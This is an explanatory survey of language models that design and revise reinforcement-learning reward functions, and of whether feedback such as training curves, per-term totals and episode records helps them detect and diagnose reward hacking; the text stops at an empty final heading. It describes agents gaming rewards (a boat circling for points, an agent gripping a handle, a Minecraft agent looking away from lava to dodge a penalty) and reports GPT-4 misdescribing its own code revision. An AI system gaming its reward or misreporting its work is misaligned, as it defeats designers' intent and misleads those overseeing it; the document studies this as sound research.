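# Can language models notice that a reward function is being exploited, and which feedback helps them diagnose it?

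## Reward functions written by language models, and what it means to notice exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what followed. One pass through the task is an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The sum of the rewards is the return. Later rewards often count for slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected return. The designers can convey what they want only through the reward function, the code or model that computes the reward.

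Language models now write reward functions, read the logs of the training that follows, and revise what they wrote. At least one research group says the models notice when a revision has made the reward function worse. Whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as noticing and on what can go wrong with a reward function.

A reward that only checks whether a task is finished is often easy to specify but hard to learn from. For example, if a simulated robot arm has to stack one cube on another, a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else describes the task exactly. But an agent that starts by moving at random may never finish a stack, so it would have nothing to learn from. This kind of reward is called sparse. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which also rewards the steps along the way, here reaching the cube, grasping it and lifting it. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao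 et al., 2023) similarly describes shaping as encouragement for key intermediate steps. A shaped reward is a sum, and each part of it is called a reward term. Choosing the terms and their sizes is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

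An agent collects the extra reward whether or not the steps lead to the goal. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it, and assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. On that reading, the agent learned rather well from a reward function that rewards circling more than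 racing.

Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly doing and undoing an action. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recall this result, which goes back to Ng and colleagues (1999), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Each state s has a potential Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose that holding a key has potential c and not holding it has potential 0. Picking the key up then earns γc and dropping it earns −c, so the round trip earns (γ − 1)c, which is zero or slightly less. A plain bonus of 0.2 for each pick-up is not taken back when the agent drops the key. If reaching the goal earns 1, an agent that picks up the key once and reaches the goal earns 1.2, while one that picks up and drops the key seven times earns 1.4 without ever opening the door (ignoring discounting). Reward code from a language model is not guaranteed to be potential-based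 unless someone enforces that form, and Wang, Tang and colleagues do not enforce it in theirs. They note that giving a bonus only once stops the accumulation but can still change which trajectories score best. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the more general point that each added shaping component gives the agent something new to exploit.

### Reward hacking and negative optimisation

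Reward hacking, or exploitation, occurs when an agent's reward rises while its performance on the true objective stays flat or falls. The true objective is what the designers want done, usually measured by task success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimization among the synonyms or closely related terms.

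Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied what they call the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the reward function used in training, the proxy, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward function. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

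J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no change of behaviour raises one reward while lowering the other. An omission can therefore be harmless, but it is not obvious in advance which omissions are.

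This definition concerns what could happen, and it is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy alike or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Practically every shaped reward is therefore hackable, so a designer learns almost nothing from finding that a given one is. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues for a threshold on the true reward, below which reward hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also remarks on the strictness, and in one of its proofs applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward. This narrowing is useful to anyone reading a training log, who can compare an earlier and a later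 snapshot of the same agent and check whether the return went up while success went down.

Even then, the strict inequality needs loosening, because on a sparse task the success rate tends to begin at zero and cannot fall. An agent that collected grasping bonuses for a million steps without lifting anything would pass the two-snapshot test. The wording is therefore "flat or falls". Under this looser wording, though, an agent that learns slowly without exploiting the reward looks the same as an exploiter for a while, because its return climbs as it learns to reach and grasp, and its successes come later. A run can also look healthy at first and go wrong later. Skalse and colleagues illustrate a pattern from earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward first rise together, and then the true reward collapses, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps climbing. A log that ends before the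 collapse would show no sign of it.

Negative optimisation is a revision of the reward function after which the trained agent does worse on the true objective. If π is the agent trained on the old code and π′ the agent trained on the new code, then J₂(π′) < J₂(π). Reward hacking happens within a training run, while negative optimisation happens between two versions of the code, and either can occur without the other. For example, if a revision halves the points for every target in the boat race, the boat keeps circling because nothing else in the game gives points. The exploitation continues, but the revision has not made performance worse. If a revision instead shrinks a grasping bonus until the agent can no longer learn from it, the new agent has a low return and a low success rate. It does worse than the old agent without exploiting the reward function.

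Reward hacking can be detected from a single log, but detecting negative optimisation requires comparing two. Their returns are not comparable, because the revision changes the units of the return, so the comparison needs a measure that stays fixed across versions, such as the success rate. The same reward code can also produce a good agent on one training run and a poor one on the next, and how much this matters varies by task. Wang, Tang and colleagues measured it on DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Success rates there had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between reward functions written by a language model, and 0.3 points between training runs on the same function. A drop after a revision in that setting almost certainly comes from the revision. In their simulated robot tasks with continuous movement, most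 of the variation was unrelated to the choice of reward function, so a drop between two single runs is weak evidence that the revision did harm.

### The design loop

Systems in which a language model designs rewards follow much the same loop. Someone describes the task and the variables that the code may use. The language model, called the designer here, writes a reward function. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on that function. Training produces a log, which may include the return, the success rate, the total for each reward term, or a step-by-step record of some episodes. The designer receives the log, or someone's comment on the run, and revises the code.

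Wang, Tang and colleagues describe the loop as a short algorithm. The designer writes a Python function, and a sandbox checks that it runs, with up to three retries. The function then goes through a probe run of 500 episodes. If the success rate reaches a set threshold, the loop stops. Otherwise, a program compares the results with fixed rules, and the designer gets back its old code, the numbers and any warnings the rules triggered. After at most three rounds, the current function goes into full training for 3,000 episodes. One rule triggers a warning when the mean shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. The researchers call this an operational heuristic, "not proof of reward hacking". Ordinary code therefore detects the possible exploitation, and the language model reads the warning.

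Four earlier systems differ in how they provide feedback on the reward function. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model in two stages, first to expand the user's instruction into a description of the motion and then to turn that description into reward code. A planner computes the robot's movements from the reward in real time, without training an agent, while the user watches and asks for corrections. In Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained agent after every training cycle and comments in ordinary language. When a simulated four-legged robot lay down the wrong way up in one test task, the person corrected it by saying that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". Eureka replaces the person with a score for the true objective and an automatic summary of how each reward term changed during training. *A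 Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) introduced CARD, which splits the work between a Coder that writes and checks the code and an Evaluator that supplies process, trajectory and preference feedback.

| System | Source of the feedback | Queries to the language model | Training of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
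| Language to Rewards, by Yu and colleagues | The user, in dialogue | 2 per instruction, one for each stage | None; a planner acts on the reward directly |
| Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues | A person who watches videos of the agent | 1 per version, plus fixes for code that crashes | Once per version; the experiment had two rounds of feedback |
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | A task score and an automatic training summary | 80 per run (5 rounds of 16 candidates) | Once for every candidate that executes |
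| CARD, by Sun and colleagues | An automatic Evaluator | 3 | Skipped when a version fails a check on preferences |

Sun and colleagues report 96 queries for Eureka, but Eureka's own description gives 80 queries per run and five runs per environment. For Language to Rewards, they report 2 queries in their text but 1 in their table.

A more important difference between these systems is who or what has to notice a bad reward function. In Language to Rewards and Text2Reward, a person sees that the behaviour is wrong and describes the problem, and the model only has to turn that description into code. In Eureka, hardly anyone needs to notice a bad revision, because the algorithm replaces its stored best reward function only when a new candidate scores higher. This protects the final output but not the next round, which builds on the best candidate of the latest round even though that candidate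 may be worse than an earlier one. Ma and colleagues add the training summary to help the model understand its failures, since a score alone doesn't show why a reward function works, but the search could improve even if the model made no sense of the summary. CARD uses only three queries and has no large batch of candidates to select from, so it depends much more on the model's own reading of the feedback.

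### CARD's claim about its dialogue history

CARD keeps the full dialogue in the designer's context, including each version of the code and the feedback on it. Sun and colleagues write that a model with this history is "capable of immediately introspecting when negative optimization occurs". They do not define negative optimisation, and none of their experiments tests this claim directly.

The claim is plausible. With the history in view, the model has both versions of the code and their success rates, so it can notice a large drop by comparing them. Even a very capable model could not do this from the latest version alone, so it needs the history or something like it. But having the history does not guarantee that the model will use it well. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods that generate reward functions one after another make poor use of historical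 feedback, though this is a general criticism and not a test of CARD.

"Introspecting" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the model, on seeing the new log, states that its last change did harm, or only that its next version tends to be better. Success rates bear only on the second meaning. Sun and colleagues report two tasks on which results fell after a third revision, so negative optimisation did occur in their system. This does not refute the claim, which is about what the model does after such a fall, but these cases could have been used to test it. CARD's algorithm also outputs its last revision without testing it, so if that revision is harmful, the model has no later log from which to notice the harm.

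### Detection, diagnosis and repair

A sentence like CARD's doesn't distinguish between detection, diagnosis and repair, and a designer can succeed at one but fail at another. Detection is seeing that something is wrong, diagnosis is finding the cause, and repair is changing the reward function so that the problem stops. A designer may detect that the success rate has collapsed without knowing why. It may correctly identify the grasping bonus as the cause, then cut it so far that the agent never learns to grasp. It may also repair a fault it never detected, by rewriting the whole function for some other reason.

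Testing whether a model can detect exploitation requires healthy runs as well as exploited ones. A model that flags every log as exploited will catch every case, so the test has to measure both correct and false alarm rates, on runs that someone has sorted independently by the true objective. The design loop alone can't provide this evidence. It prompts the model for a revision after each unsatisfactory run, so a changed reward function shows only that the model followed the prompt. To demonstrate detection, the model would have to be free to answer that nothing is wrong, and be right when it does. The contents of the log also matter. If the log prints the success rate beside the return, detecting exploitation may only require comparing two columns of numbers, which the threshold rule of Wang, Tang and colleagues does without a language model.

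To diagnose exploitation, a model must correctly identify which reward term is being exploited and how. Language models produce fluent explanations of almost any log, so their diagnoses need an independent check. An experimenter can plant a known fault in the reward code and see whether the model names it. If the fault isn't known beforehand, the experimenter can change only the term the model blames and train again. If this stops the exploitation and changing a different term does not, the diagnosis was correct.

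Testing a repair requires a new training run, preferably several with different random seeds. The exploit should be gone and performance on the true objective should have improved. Both conditions matter because deleting a reward term will usually end its exploitation but may leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

If the agent succeeds more often after three rounds of feedback, that does not necessarily mean the model understood anything, because a fresh attempt might have scored better too. Suppose that half of the reward functions a model writes for some task work well and half fail. If the model starts from a failure, writes three new ones without feedback and keeps the best, the result is a working reward function in seven cases out of eight. This supposition is plausible, given that Wang, Tang and colleagues found a spread of 47.5 points between reward functions for the same task.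 They ran a roughly similar comparison, in which four independent calls to the model were competitive with their feedback loop when both used the same total number of training episodes.

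## Training curves and totals for each reward term (process feedback)

Process feedback summarises a training run over time, as text that a language model can read. Ma and colleagues built a version into Eureka and called it reward reflection. They argued that success depends partly on the learning algorithm, so it helps the language model to see how well that algorithm increased each reward term, which a final score does not show.

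### How a program builds the log

For reward reflection, the reward function has to return the total reward and a dictionary with the current value of every reward term. While the agent trains, a program records the term values at regular checkpoints, along with the episode length and the fitness, which is Eureka's name for its measure of the true objective. In a cabinet-opening task, the fitness is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. For a running robot, it is forward progress. The program then prints a line for each quantity, listing about ten snapshots in order, then the maximum, mean and minimum. The model receives these lines with some tips for interpreting them, along with the reward code.

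Sun and colleagues record much the same things in CARD. At each evaluation during training, the program averages the return, episode length, success rate and episode total of each reward term. At regular intervals, it writes these averages as a line of text that begins with the training step. Ordinary code does all of this, so the log requires no extra queries to the language model.

Eureka's printed values for each reward term appear to be averages per step, while CARD's are sums over an episode, and this can change how a run looks. In one Eureka run, the reward for training a simulated humanoid to run included a term for torso height. The term stayed near 3.27 per step while episodes grew from about 32 steps to about 136. Summed over an episode, it would have risen from roughly 104 to 446, which could be misread as the robot learning to stand taller. Dividing the totals by episode length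 would show that its posture hardly changed.

### Why the log needs an independent measure of success

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. The reward function gives 20 points for reaching the handle, 1 for each step gripping it, and 60 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode. The table shows two invented training runs.

| Training steps | Return, run A | Return, run B | Success rate, run A | Success rate, run B |
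|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 200,000 | 50 | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 300,000 | 90 | 90 | 65% | 0% |
| 400,000 | 120 | 120 | 100% | 0% |

In run A the agent learns to open the drawer, and in run B it learns to hold the handle until time runs out. If the log contains only the return, the two runs look identical, so any reader has to give both the same verdict and will either raise a false alarm on run A or miss the exploitation in run B. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the log distinguishes the two runs.

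Totals for each term would distinguish these two runs. At 400,000 steps, run A earns 20 for reaching, 40 for gripping and 60 for opening, while run B earns 20, 100 and 0. But this works only because the opening term measures opening. Suppose it instead rewarded movement of the handle, and the handle could rattle while the drawer stayed shut. An agent that rattled the handle could then match the successful agent on every term. Because the designer wrote the terms, the designer's misunderstanding of the task can distort the reward and the log in the same way.

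A success rate avoids this problem if the environment computes it with its own test, but a success bonus inside the reward function may not. In CARD's final code for a door-unlocking task, the bonus depends on an object being close to the goal and the gripper being partly open, and the model wrote in a comment that it was inferring success from these conditions. *RDA* (2026), which presents a reward design agent, takes a safer approach in the prompt for its Eureka baseline. The prompt shows the model the environment's actual success condition and requires it to add a large one-time bonus for meeting that condition. If the model copies the condition faithfully, the success rate is the average total of that term divided by the size of the bonus.

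Comparing the reward with one that an expert wrote is not a good substitute, because the comparison can make an effective reward look like a mistake. Ma and colleagues use a normalised score that is 0 for training on the fitness alone and 1 for training on the human-written reward. One of Eureka's functions for the cabinet task scored 11.98, although its values had a correlation of −0.30 with those of the human reward.

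However, someone has to supply the independent measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes this as a serious limitation of Eureka, which cannot define good performance for itself. The measure may also leave things out, and a log can reveal exploitation only relative to what its success measure covers. When Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the running humanoid in place of the automatic summary, the person complained of a squat jump, then a "duck walk" with a very low torso, then hopping on one foot. A measure of forward progress does not penalise any of these. Twenty people later compared videos of the agent trained with these comments and the best agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the first, even though it ran somewhat slower.

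### Signs of exploitation in the curves

The most obvious sign that a reward function is being exploited is a high return with a success rate near zero. Doubling every reward term doubles the return, so whether a return is high is best judged against what a successful episode would earn. If the return has levelled off at a substantial value without a single success, the agent has probably settled on doing something other than the task.

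The term totals then suggest where the return comes from. In a CARD log for a cube-lifting task, the grasping term totals 77.25 while the success rate is 0.00%. But a term can dominate the reward without being exploited. In Eureka's humanoid run, the velocity term reached 204 per step, over 98% of the reward, while the posture term reached about 3.3. The task was to run fast, and the measure of forward progress rose from −0.05 to 3.67 over the same snapshots.

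A term that never changes is harder to interpret. The agent may be unable to influence it, other terms may outweigh it, or the agent may already satisfy it. The humanoid's posture term may have been constant because the robot was upright whenever it ran. In another Eureka run, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. The only reward term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 from the second snapshot onwards, while the number of consecutive successes (confusingly labelled a success rate in the log) climbed from 0.83 to 8.83. This is probably because a new target appears whenever the hand reaches the old one, so an improving hand reaches more targets without being closer to them on average.

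A rising return with falling success is much stronger evidence of exploitation, because slow learning does not explain a fall in success. Seeing this pattern requires snapshots in chronological order. *RDA* describes its Eureka baseline as using only the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term. If a log summarised success the same way, a rise from 0% to 20%, 40% and then 60% would look the same as a fall through those values in reverse.

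Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw such a collapse in *RHYVE* when they trained eight agents directly on a reward close to the task itself, which was to open a cabinet. Average success peaked at 0.215 but ended at 0.022, so a log that recorded only maxima would have hidden most of the decline. Since the reward was meant to be faithful to the task, unstable training is a more likely cause than exploitation. A fall in success therefore isn't enough to diagnose exploitation, and the reader also needs the return over the same period.

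Early snapshots are a less reliable guide to the best reward than later ones. Wu and colleagues also copied partly trained agents, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared their success. When the copies came from early in training, the rankings were unstable or a dense reward designed to get learning started came first. When they came from later in training, a different reward consistently came first. A designer that reacts to the first part of a curve may therefore discard the reward function that would have worked best in the end.

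### CARD's revision tips, and how a model used similar ones

CARD's revision prompt contains three tips for analysing the feedback, taken almost word for word from Eureka:

- If success rates are always near zero, the model "must rewrite the entire reward function".
- If a reward term is nearly constant, the agent cannot optimise it as written, and the model may rescale it, rewrite it or discard it.
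- If a reward term is much larger than the others, the model must rescale it.

None of these tips mentions exploitation. Suppose that success peaks at 60% and then falls to 30% while the return keeps rising, every term changes, and no term is much larger than the rest. This is one of the clearest cases of exploitation that a log can show, but no tip applies, so a model that only followed the checklist would find nothing to correct. If success stays at zero, a tip does apply, but it prescribes the same complete rewrite whether a bonus is being exploited or is too small to learn from. The rewrite may remove the exploit without the model having identified it.

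The prompt leaves room for diagnosis because Sun and colleagues also ask the model to analyse the feedback step by step and explain each change in a comment. Ma and colleagues' Eureka prompt has the same tips, and the replies they published suggest that the model did not follow them mechanically. In a kettle-pouring task, the model noted that success was near zero but kept all three reward terms, changing their scales and weights. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 0.91 with the revised function, compared with 0.11 for the human-written original. In the object-turning run, the model judged the flat term "mostly adequate" and pointed to the rising success figures. This was a better interpretation than it would have reached by following the tip about constant terms.

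The model's reply on a throwing and catching task was much worse. In the log, success reached 0.25 and then fell through 0.17 and 0.14 to 0.03. Meanwhile, the object's average distance from its target shrank or held steady, so the reward was probably still rising. This looks like the pattern described above, though one noisy run could produce it by chance. The model wrote that success rates were "improving over time" and proposed making the reward more sensitive to rotation while leaving the distance term as it was.

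The code did something else. Write d for the distance from the target and r for the rotation error. The old and new reward functions simplify to

old: exp(−10d − 0.2r)  
new: exp(−12.5d − 0.1r).

The model misread the curve and misdescribed its own revision, which halved the weight on rotation and increased the weight on distance by a quarter. Success still rose from 0.33 to 0.64, possibly because the success test for this task measures only distance, so the new function happened to be closer to the true objective.

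The object-turning run contains a similar mismatch. The model added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For any velocity v above 5, the penalty was exp(−10(v − 5)), which is close to 1 just above the threshold and almost 0 by v = 6. The fastest rotations therefore received almost no penalty, yet the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

These few replies are not enough to estimate an error rate, and they come from an early version of GPT-4, so current models may well do better. But anyone who looked only at the scores would have credited the model with two correct diagnoses.

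### How much reward reflection adds

Ma and colleagues tested reward reflection by cutting the feedback down to snapshots of the fitness, without the reward terms. The average normalised score over nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell more on tasks where the robot had more variables to control. For this comparison they averaged over independent restarts of the search instead of taking the best one, because the average better reflects how the model's behaviour changed.

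This is decent evidence that the term values help the model revise its code, but it doesn't test whether the model can detect that the reward is being exploited. The fitness curve alone shows that the agent is failing, but not whether the agent is collecting reward in some other way. Ma and colleagues measured how well the resulting agents performed, not whether the model's statements about the logs were correct.

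Eureka selects the fittest candidate in each round in both versions, and this selection contributes to the result. Suppose only one revision in ten is an improvement. If all 16 candidates in a round run, the chance that at least one is an improvement is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Selecting by fitness score would often find it even if the model could not interpret the log.

Another comparison in Eureka shows that repeated sampling isn't the whole explanation, since two rounds of 16 candidates beat 32 first attempts on both groups of tasks. But the second round starts from the winning code as well as its log, so the advantage may come from building on a good function. To isolate reflection, one could run Eureka with and without the term values while choosing the candidate to revise at random, so that selection by fitness couldn't explain any remaining difference.

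CARD comes closer to this, since it has no large batch to select from. Sun and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn on three tasks and report that performance could drop significantly. Removing process feedback takes away both the success curve and the term totals, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the model needed. The plots cover five random seeds. If the seeds vary only the agent's training, the plots don't show how much results vary between dialogues with the designer.

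### Richer training statistics in recent systems

Eureka keeps only the latest selected reward function and its log in the model's context, so the model can't compare two versions, as it must to notice negative optimisation. *MLREF* (2026) is a system that assembles reward functions from reusable modules. From the second round onwards, it gives the model the best set of modules so far and the previous round's set, each with its training results, along with the plan behind the previous round's changes. The model analyses each module's trend and attributes changes in performance to particular differences between the two sets. If performance has worsened, the model has to find the weaknesses in the plan and propose a new direction.

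This is much closer to diagnosing a harmful revision than anything in CARD's tips. Comparing results can establish that there was a regression, and the model then has to explain it. Its explanation may be wrong, especially if the previous round changed several modules at once. Retraining with only the suspected module restored would test the explanation.

*GIFT* (2026) applies a similar loop to financial trading, where the language model designs both the agent's inputs and its reward. The feedback includes the trend and variability of the reward, measures of how informative each input is, and statistics on the resulting portfolio. Some of these statistics test whether part of the design works as intended. For example, a rule meant to limit risk counts as a failure if it doesn't control drawdown, the portfolio's loss from its previous peak. If the feedback contained only reward terms, the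 agent could appear to satisfy such a rule perfectly while the losses continued. GIFT selects its final design by performance on the historical data used during the search, so a good result on that data doesn't show that the model's revisions followed from the diagnostics.

The Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) depends more on how the model reads the log. GPT-6 Astra receives statistics for each reward term and feedback from the task evaluation, then compares the candidates itself and decides how to construct the next ones. No fixed selection rule corrects a poor choice. The search has only two rounds of two candidates each. This setup would make it fairly easy to test whether the model can read training logs, by withholding the task score from it and checking its choices against that score. Guessing would be right half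 the time, so the model would have to do clearly better than that over many tasks.

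## Step-by-step records of single episodes (trajectory feedback)

Trajectory feedback lists the state of the environment and the value of each reward term at successive steps of a few episodes, sometimes with the agent's actions. This shows when in an episode the agent receives each reward and what it is doing at the time, whereas averages over a training run show only how much each term contributes. When the agent is a language model, its transcript serves the same purpose.

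For example, a record could expose the agent that rattles the drawer handle to collect the opening reward, which the term totals could not. An invented excerpt from one of that agent's episodes might look like this:

| Step | Handle position | Drawer position | Opening term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0 cm | 0.0 cm | 0.5 |
| 61 | 0.4 cm | 0.0 cm | 0.5 |
| 62 | 0.0 cm | 0.0 cm | 0.5 |
| 63 | 0.4 cm | 0.0 cm | 0.5 |

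The opening term gives reward at every step even though the drawer never moves. A reader can see this fault without a success rate, but only because the excerpt includes the drawer's position. If it showed only the handle and the reward, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent was opening and shutting the drawer.

### How CARD selects and prints episodes

CARD collects 100 episodes in each iteration. A program selects the episodes with the highest and lowest returns. For each, it prints the return, whether the episode succeeded, and ten samples of the reward, the reward terms and various observations. CARD saves queries by not using a second language model to interpret the records, so the designer has to do all the interpretation.

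Sun and colleagues introduce this feedback as a way to compare successful and failed episodes, but their procedure selects episodes by return. This separates successes from failures only if the reward function gives successes higher returns, which a faulty one may not do. In the boat race, for example, the episode with the highest return would show the boat circling in the lagoon.

Ranking episodes by return can be misleading in the drawer task. An agent that holds the handle until time runs out earns 120, while one that opens the drawer after 10 steps of gripping earns only 90 (20 for reaching, 10 for gripping and 60 for opening). If the trained agent does both in different episodes, the exploit appears as the best episode and the quick success may appear as the worst. A designer that took higher return as a sign of better behaviour would conclude that holding the handle is better than opening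 the drawer. The success flags guard against this mistake if they come from the environment's own test. A failed episode that earns 120 alongside a successful one that earns 90 is very strong evidence that the reward function is faulty.

But the program may not select any successes. Suppose the agent opens the drawer in 60 episodes, grips the handle until time runs out in 39, and misses the handle in one. A gripping episode then has the highest return and the miss has the lowest, so the designer sees two failures and no successes. A better choice is to print the failure with the highest return and the success with the lowest. If the reward function ranks any failure above any success, it will do so for this pair.

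If every episode failed, no selection method can provide a successful one for comparison. In CARD's cube-lifting log, the success rate was 0% and the two selected episodes had returns of 95.4 and 84.7. Comparing them could show what raises the return, but not what would get the cube off the table. The records can still help, because a long stretch of grasping reward without any lifting reward suggests what is wrong, but the model has to work out from the task description what a success would look like.

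Sampling can also miss short events. CARD's episodes last up to 200 steps on one set of robot tasks and 500 on the other, so ten evenly spaced samples are 20 or 50 steps apart. An event that lasts five steps has about a one in four chance of appearing in the samples from the shorter episodes and one in ten in those from the longer ones. Samples can also miss a regular movement entirely. With a sample every 20 steps, the rattling handle would be at 0.0 cm each time. The reader would see a suspicious reward for opening while nothing appeared to move, but wouldn't see the rattling that caused it. Sun and colleagues treat the interval as a setting to tune, since robot states often change little from one step to the next. A program could also print extra samples wherever a reward term changes sharply.

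CARD's results provide little evidence about how well the model reads these records. In the door-unlocking task, the model's first revision of the reward function followed process and trajectory feedback. It added a rotation term, adjusted the weights and removed an orientation term that it had never implemented. Sun and colleagues report that this revision had no effect. Success improved only after the next revision, which followed preference feedback.

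### A second language model as the reader

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a separate language model to read episodes. They trained agents in Minecraft, including on a task where the agent starts underground with a pickaxe and has to find a diamond without dying. GPT-4 fills three roles. A Reward Designer writes the reward code, a Reward Critic reviews it before training, and a Trajectory Analyzer reads failed episodes and suggests improvements.

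The Analyzer receives the success rate and ten failed episodes, each cut to its last 32 steps. The records include the agent's actions and locations, the nearest blocks and, in principle, the rewards. The Analyzer doesn't receive the reward function, and the Designer receives only the Analyzer's comments, not the episodes.

Li and colleagues describe three rounds of revision on the diamond task:

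1. The Analyzer found that the agent was moving back and forth, which earned the reward for movement without any real exploration. The Designer changed the code to reward visits to new locations.
2. The Analyzer found that agents were dying in lava, so the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view.
3. The next agent looked up or down so that the lava left its field of view, which stopped it from exploring. The Designer restricted how far it could tilt its view, and the agent learned to turn left or right and continue the search.

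The first round is a fairly clear case of a language model detecting and diagnosing exploitation from episode records. In the second, the diagnosis was correct, but the repair created a new exploit because the agent could avoid the penalty without avoiding the lava.

The third revision worked because the agent no longer gains anything by looking up. The final code adds up the shaped terms but keeps only the sign of the sum, so a step earns 0.1, 0 or −0.1 in shaped reward. Seeing lava contributes −1 to the sum, and tilting the view too far contributes −2. If nothing else changes, either one earns −0.1, while turning sideways until the lava is out of view earns 0.

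Li and colleagues measured the Analyzer's contribution by removing it:

| Components | Escaped lava | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Designer and Critic | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| Designer and Analyzer | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| All three | 70.0% | 45.2% |

With the Critic in place, the Analyzer raised the rate of lava escapes by 29 percentage points but the success rate by less than 5. These figures reflect all of the Analyzer's suggestions together, and the experiment did not include a comparison with the same number of rewrites made without analysis. Still, the gain was largest on the problem the Analyzer had identified, which extra attempts alone would not easily explain. Before this training, the agent had learned from recorded gameplay and found a diamond in 38.9% of episodes, and training on the Designer's code alone lowered that rate.

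A correct diagnosis from the Critic can still fail to produce a repair. Li and colleagues give the example of a Designer that follows the advice to penalise lava but writes "magma" in the code. The game uses the name "lava", so the penalty would never apply.

### What the lava diagnosis required

Li and colleagues published the full exchange behind a lava diagnosis, which was not difficult to make. The Analyzer received two failed episodes. In the first, the record marks the agent as dead and lists lava as the block under its feet. The nearest lava is never more than 0.41 metres away during the 32 steps, and the agent slowly sinks, so it was probably already in the lava when the excerpt began. The record doesn't include the mistake that led to its death.

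In the second episode, the agent breaks a block, walks about a metre, and ends alive and at full health. GPT-4's analysis doesn't mention this episode. An episode on this task can last 60,000 steps, so the final 32 steps could hardly show whether the agent had been searching badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the short window hides long-term failures, such as never exploring new areas or circling lava.

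The reward lists in both records are empty, so GPT-4 made its diagnosis from the agent's behaviour alone. The behaviour was enough to recognise a death in lava, but the records could not have shown which reward term an agent was exploiting.

The exchange also contains an error that no component caught. The instructions give a weight of 1 to the signal for finding a diamond or dying, and 0.1 to the shaped signal. The published code has these weights the wrong way round, so a step towards a diamond earns ten times as much as the bonus for reaching it. The Critic reviewed code with this error three times without mentioning it, and approved it twice. The Analyzer had no chance to notice, since it saw neither the code nor the rewards. (A later version of the function has the correct weights.)

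Li and colleagues used the lava case again to test whether different language models would identify lava as the cause and add a penalty for it. They report that Mistral Medium, which they call a small model, did better than GPT-4. Few studies test diagnosis this directly, but this one covers a single case, and the cause is almost explicit in the record. A harder test would include episodes where lava is nearby but is not the cause.

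### People who watch the agent

Some faults are hard to see in numbers but obvious on video. CARD records an object's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that represent a rotation. An upright object might have the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0), and the same object upside down (0, 1, 0, 0). A model has to know the convention and work out what the change means, whereas a person watching a video would see it at once. In Text2Reward, a four-legged robot came to lie down the right way up after a person saw the fault on video.

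In Text2Reward, the person giving feedback sees the video and the agent's learning curve, but not the reward code. Xie and colleagues tested this feedback on cube stacking, using initial reward functions that a model had written either with or without an expert's reward function for a different task as an example. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% within two rounds of feedback when the model had started with an example, and the improvement was smaller when it had not.

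An accurate description of the behaviour can therefore be enough for a language model to repair its code, if the code is reasonably good to begin with. But the person giving feedback detected the problem and often did much of the diagnosis. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, and experts in reward design probably write more useful comments than the general users the method is meant for. They also did not compare these revisions with rewrites made without comments, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

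People can also measure success by watching episodes. Xie and colleagues had no expert-written reward to compare with for six movement tasks, including a backflip and waving a leg, so they watched 100 episodes of each task and agreed on which had succeeded.

### Vision-language models that watch the agent

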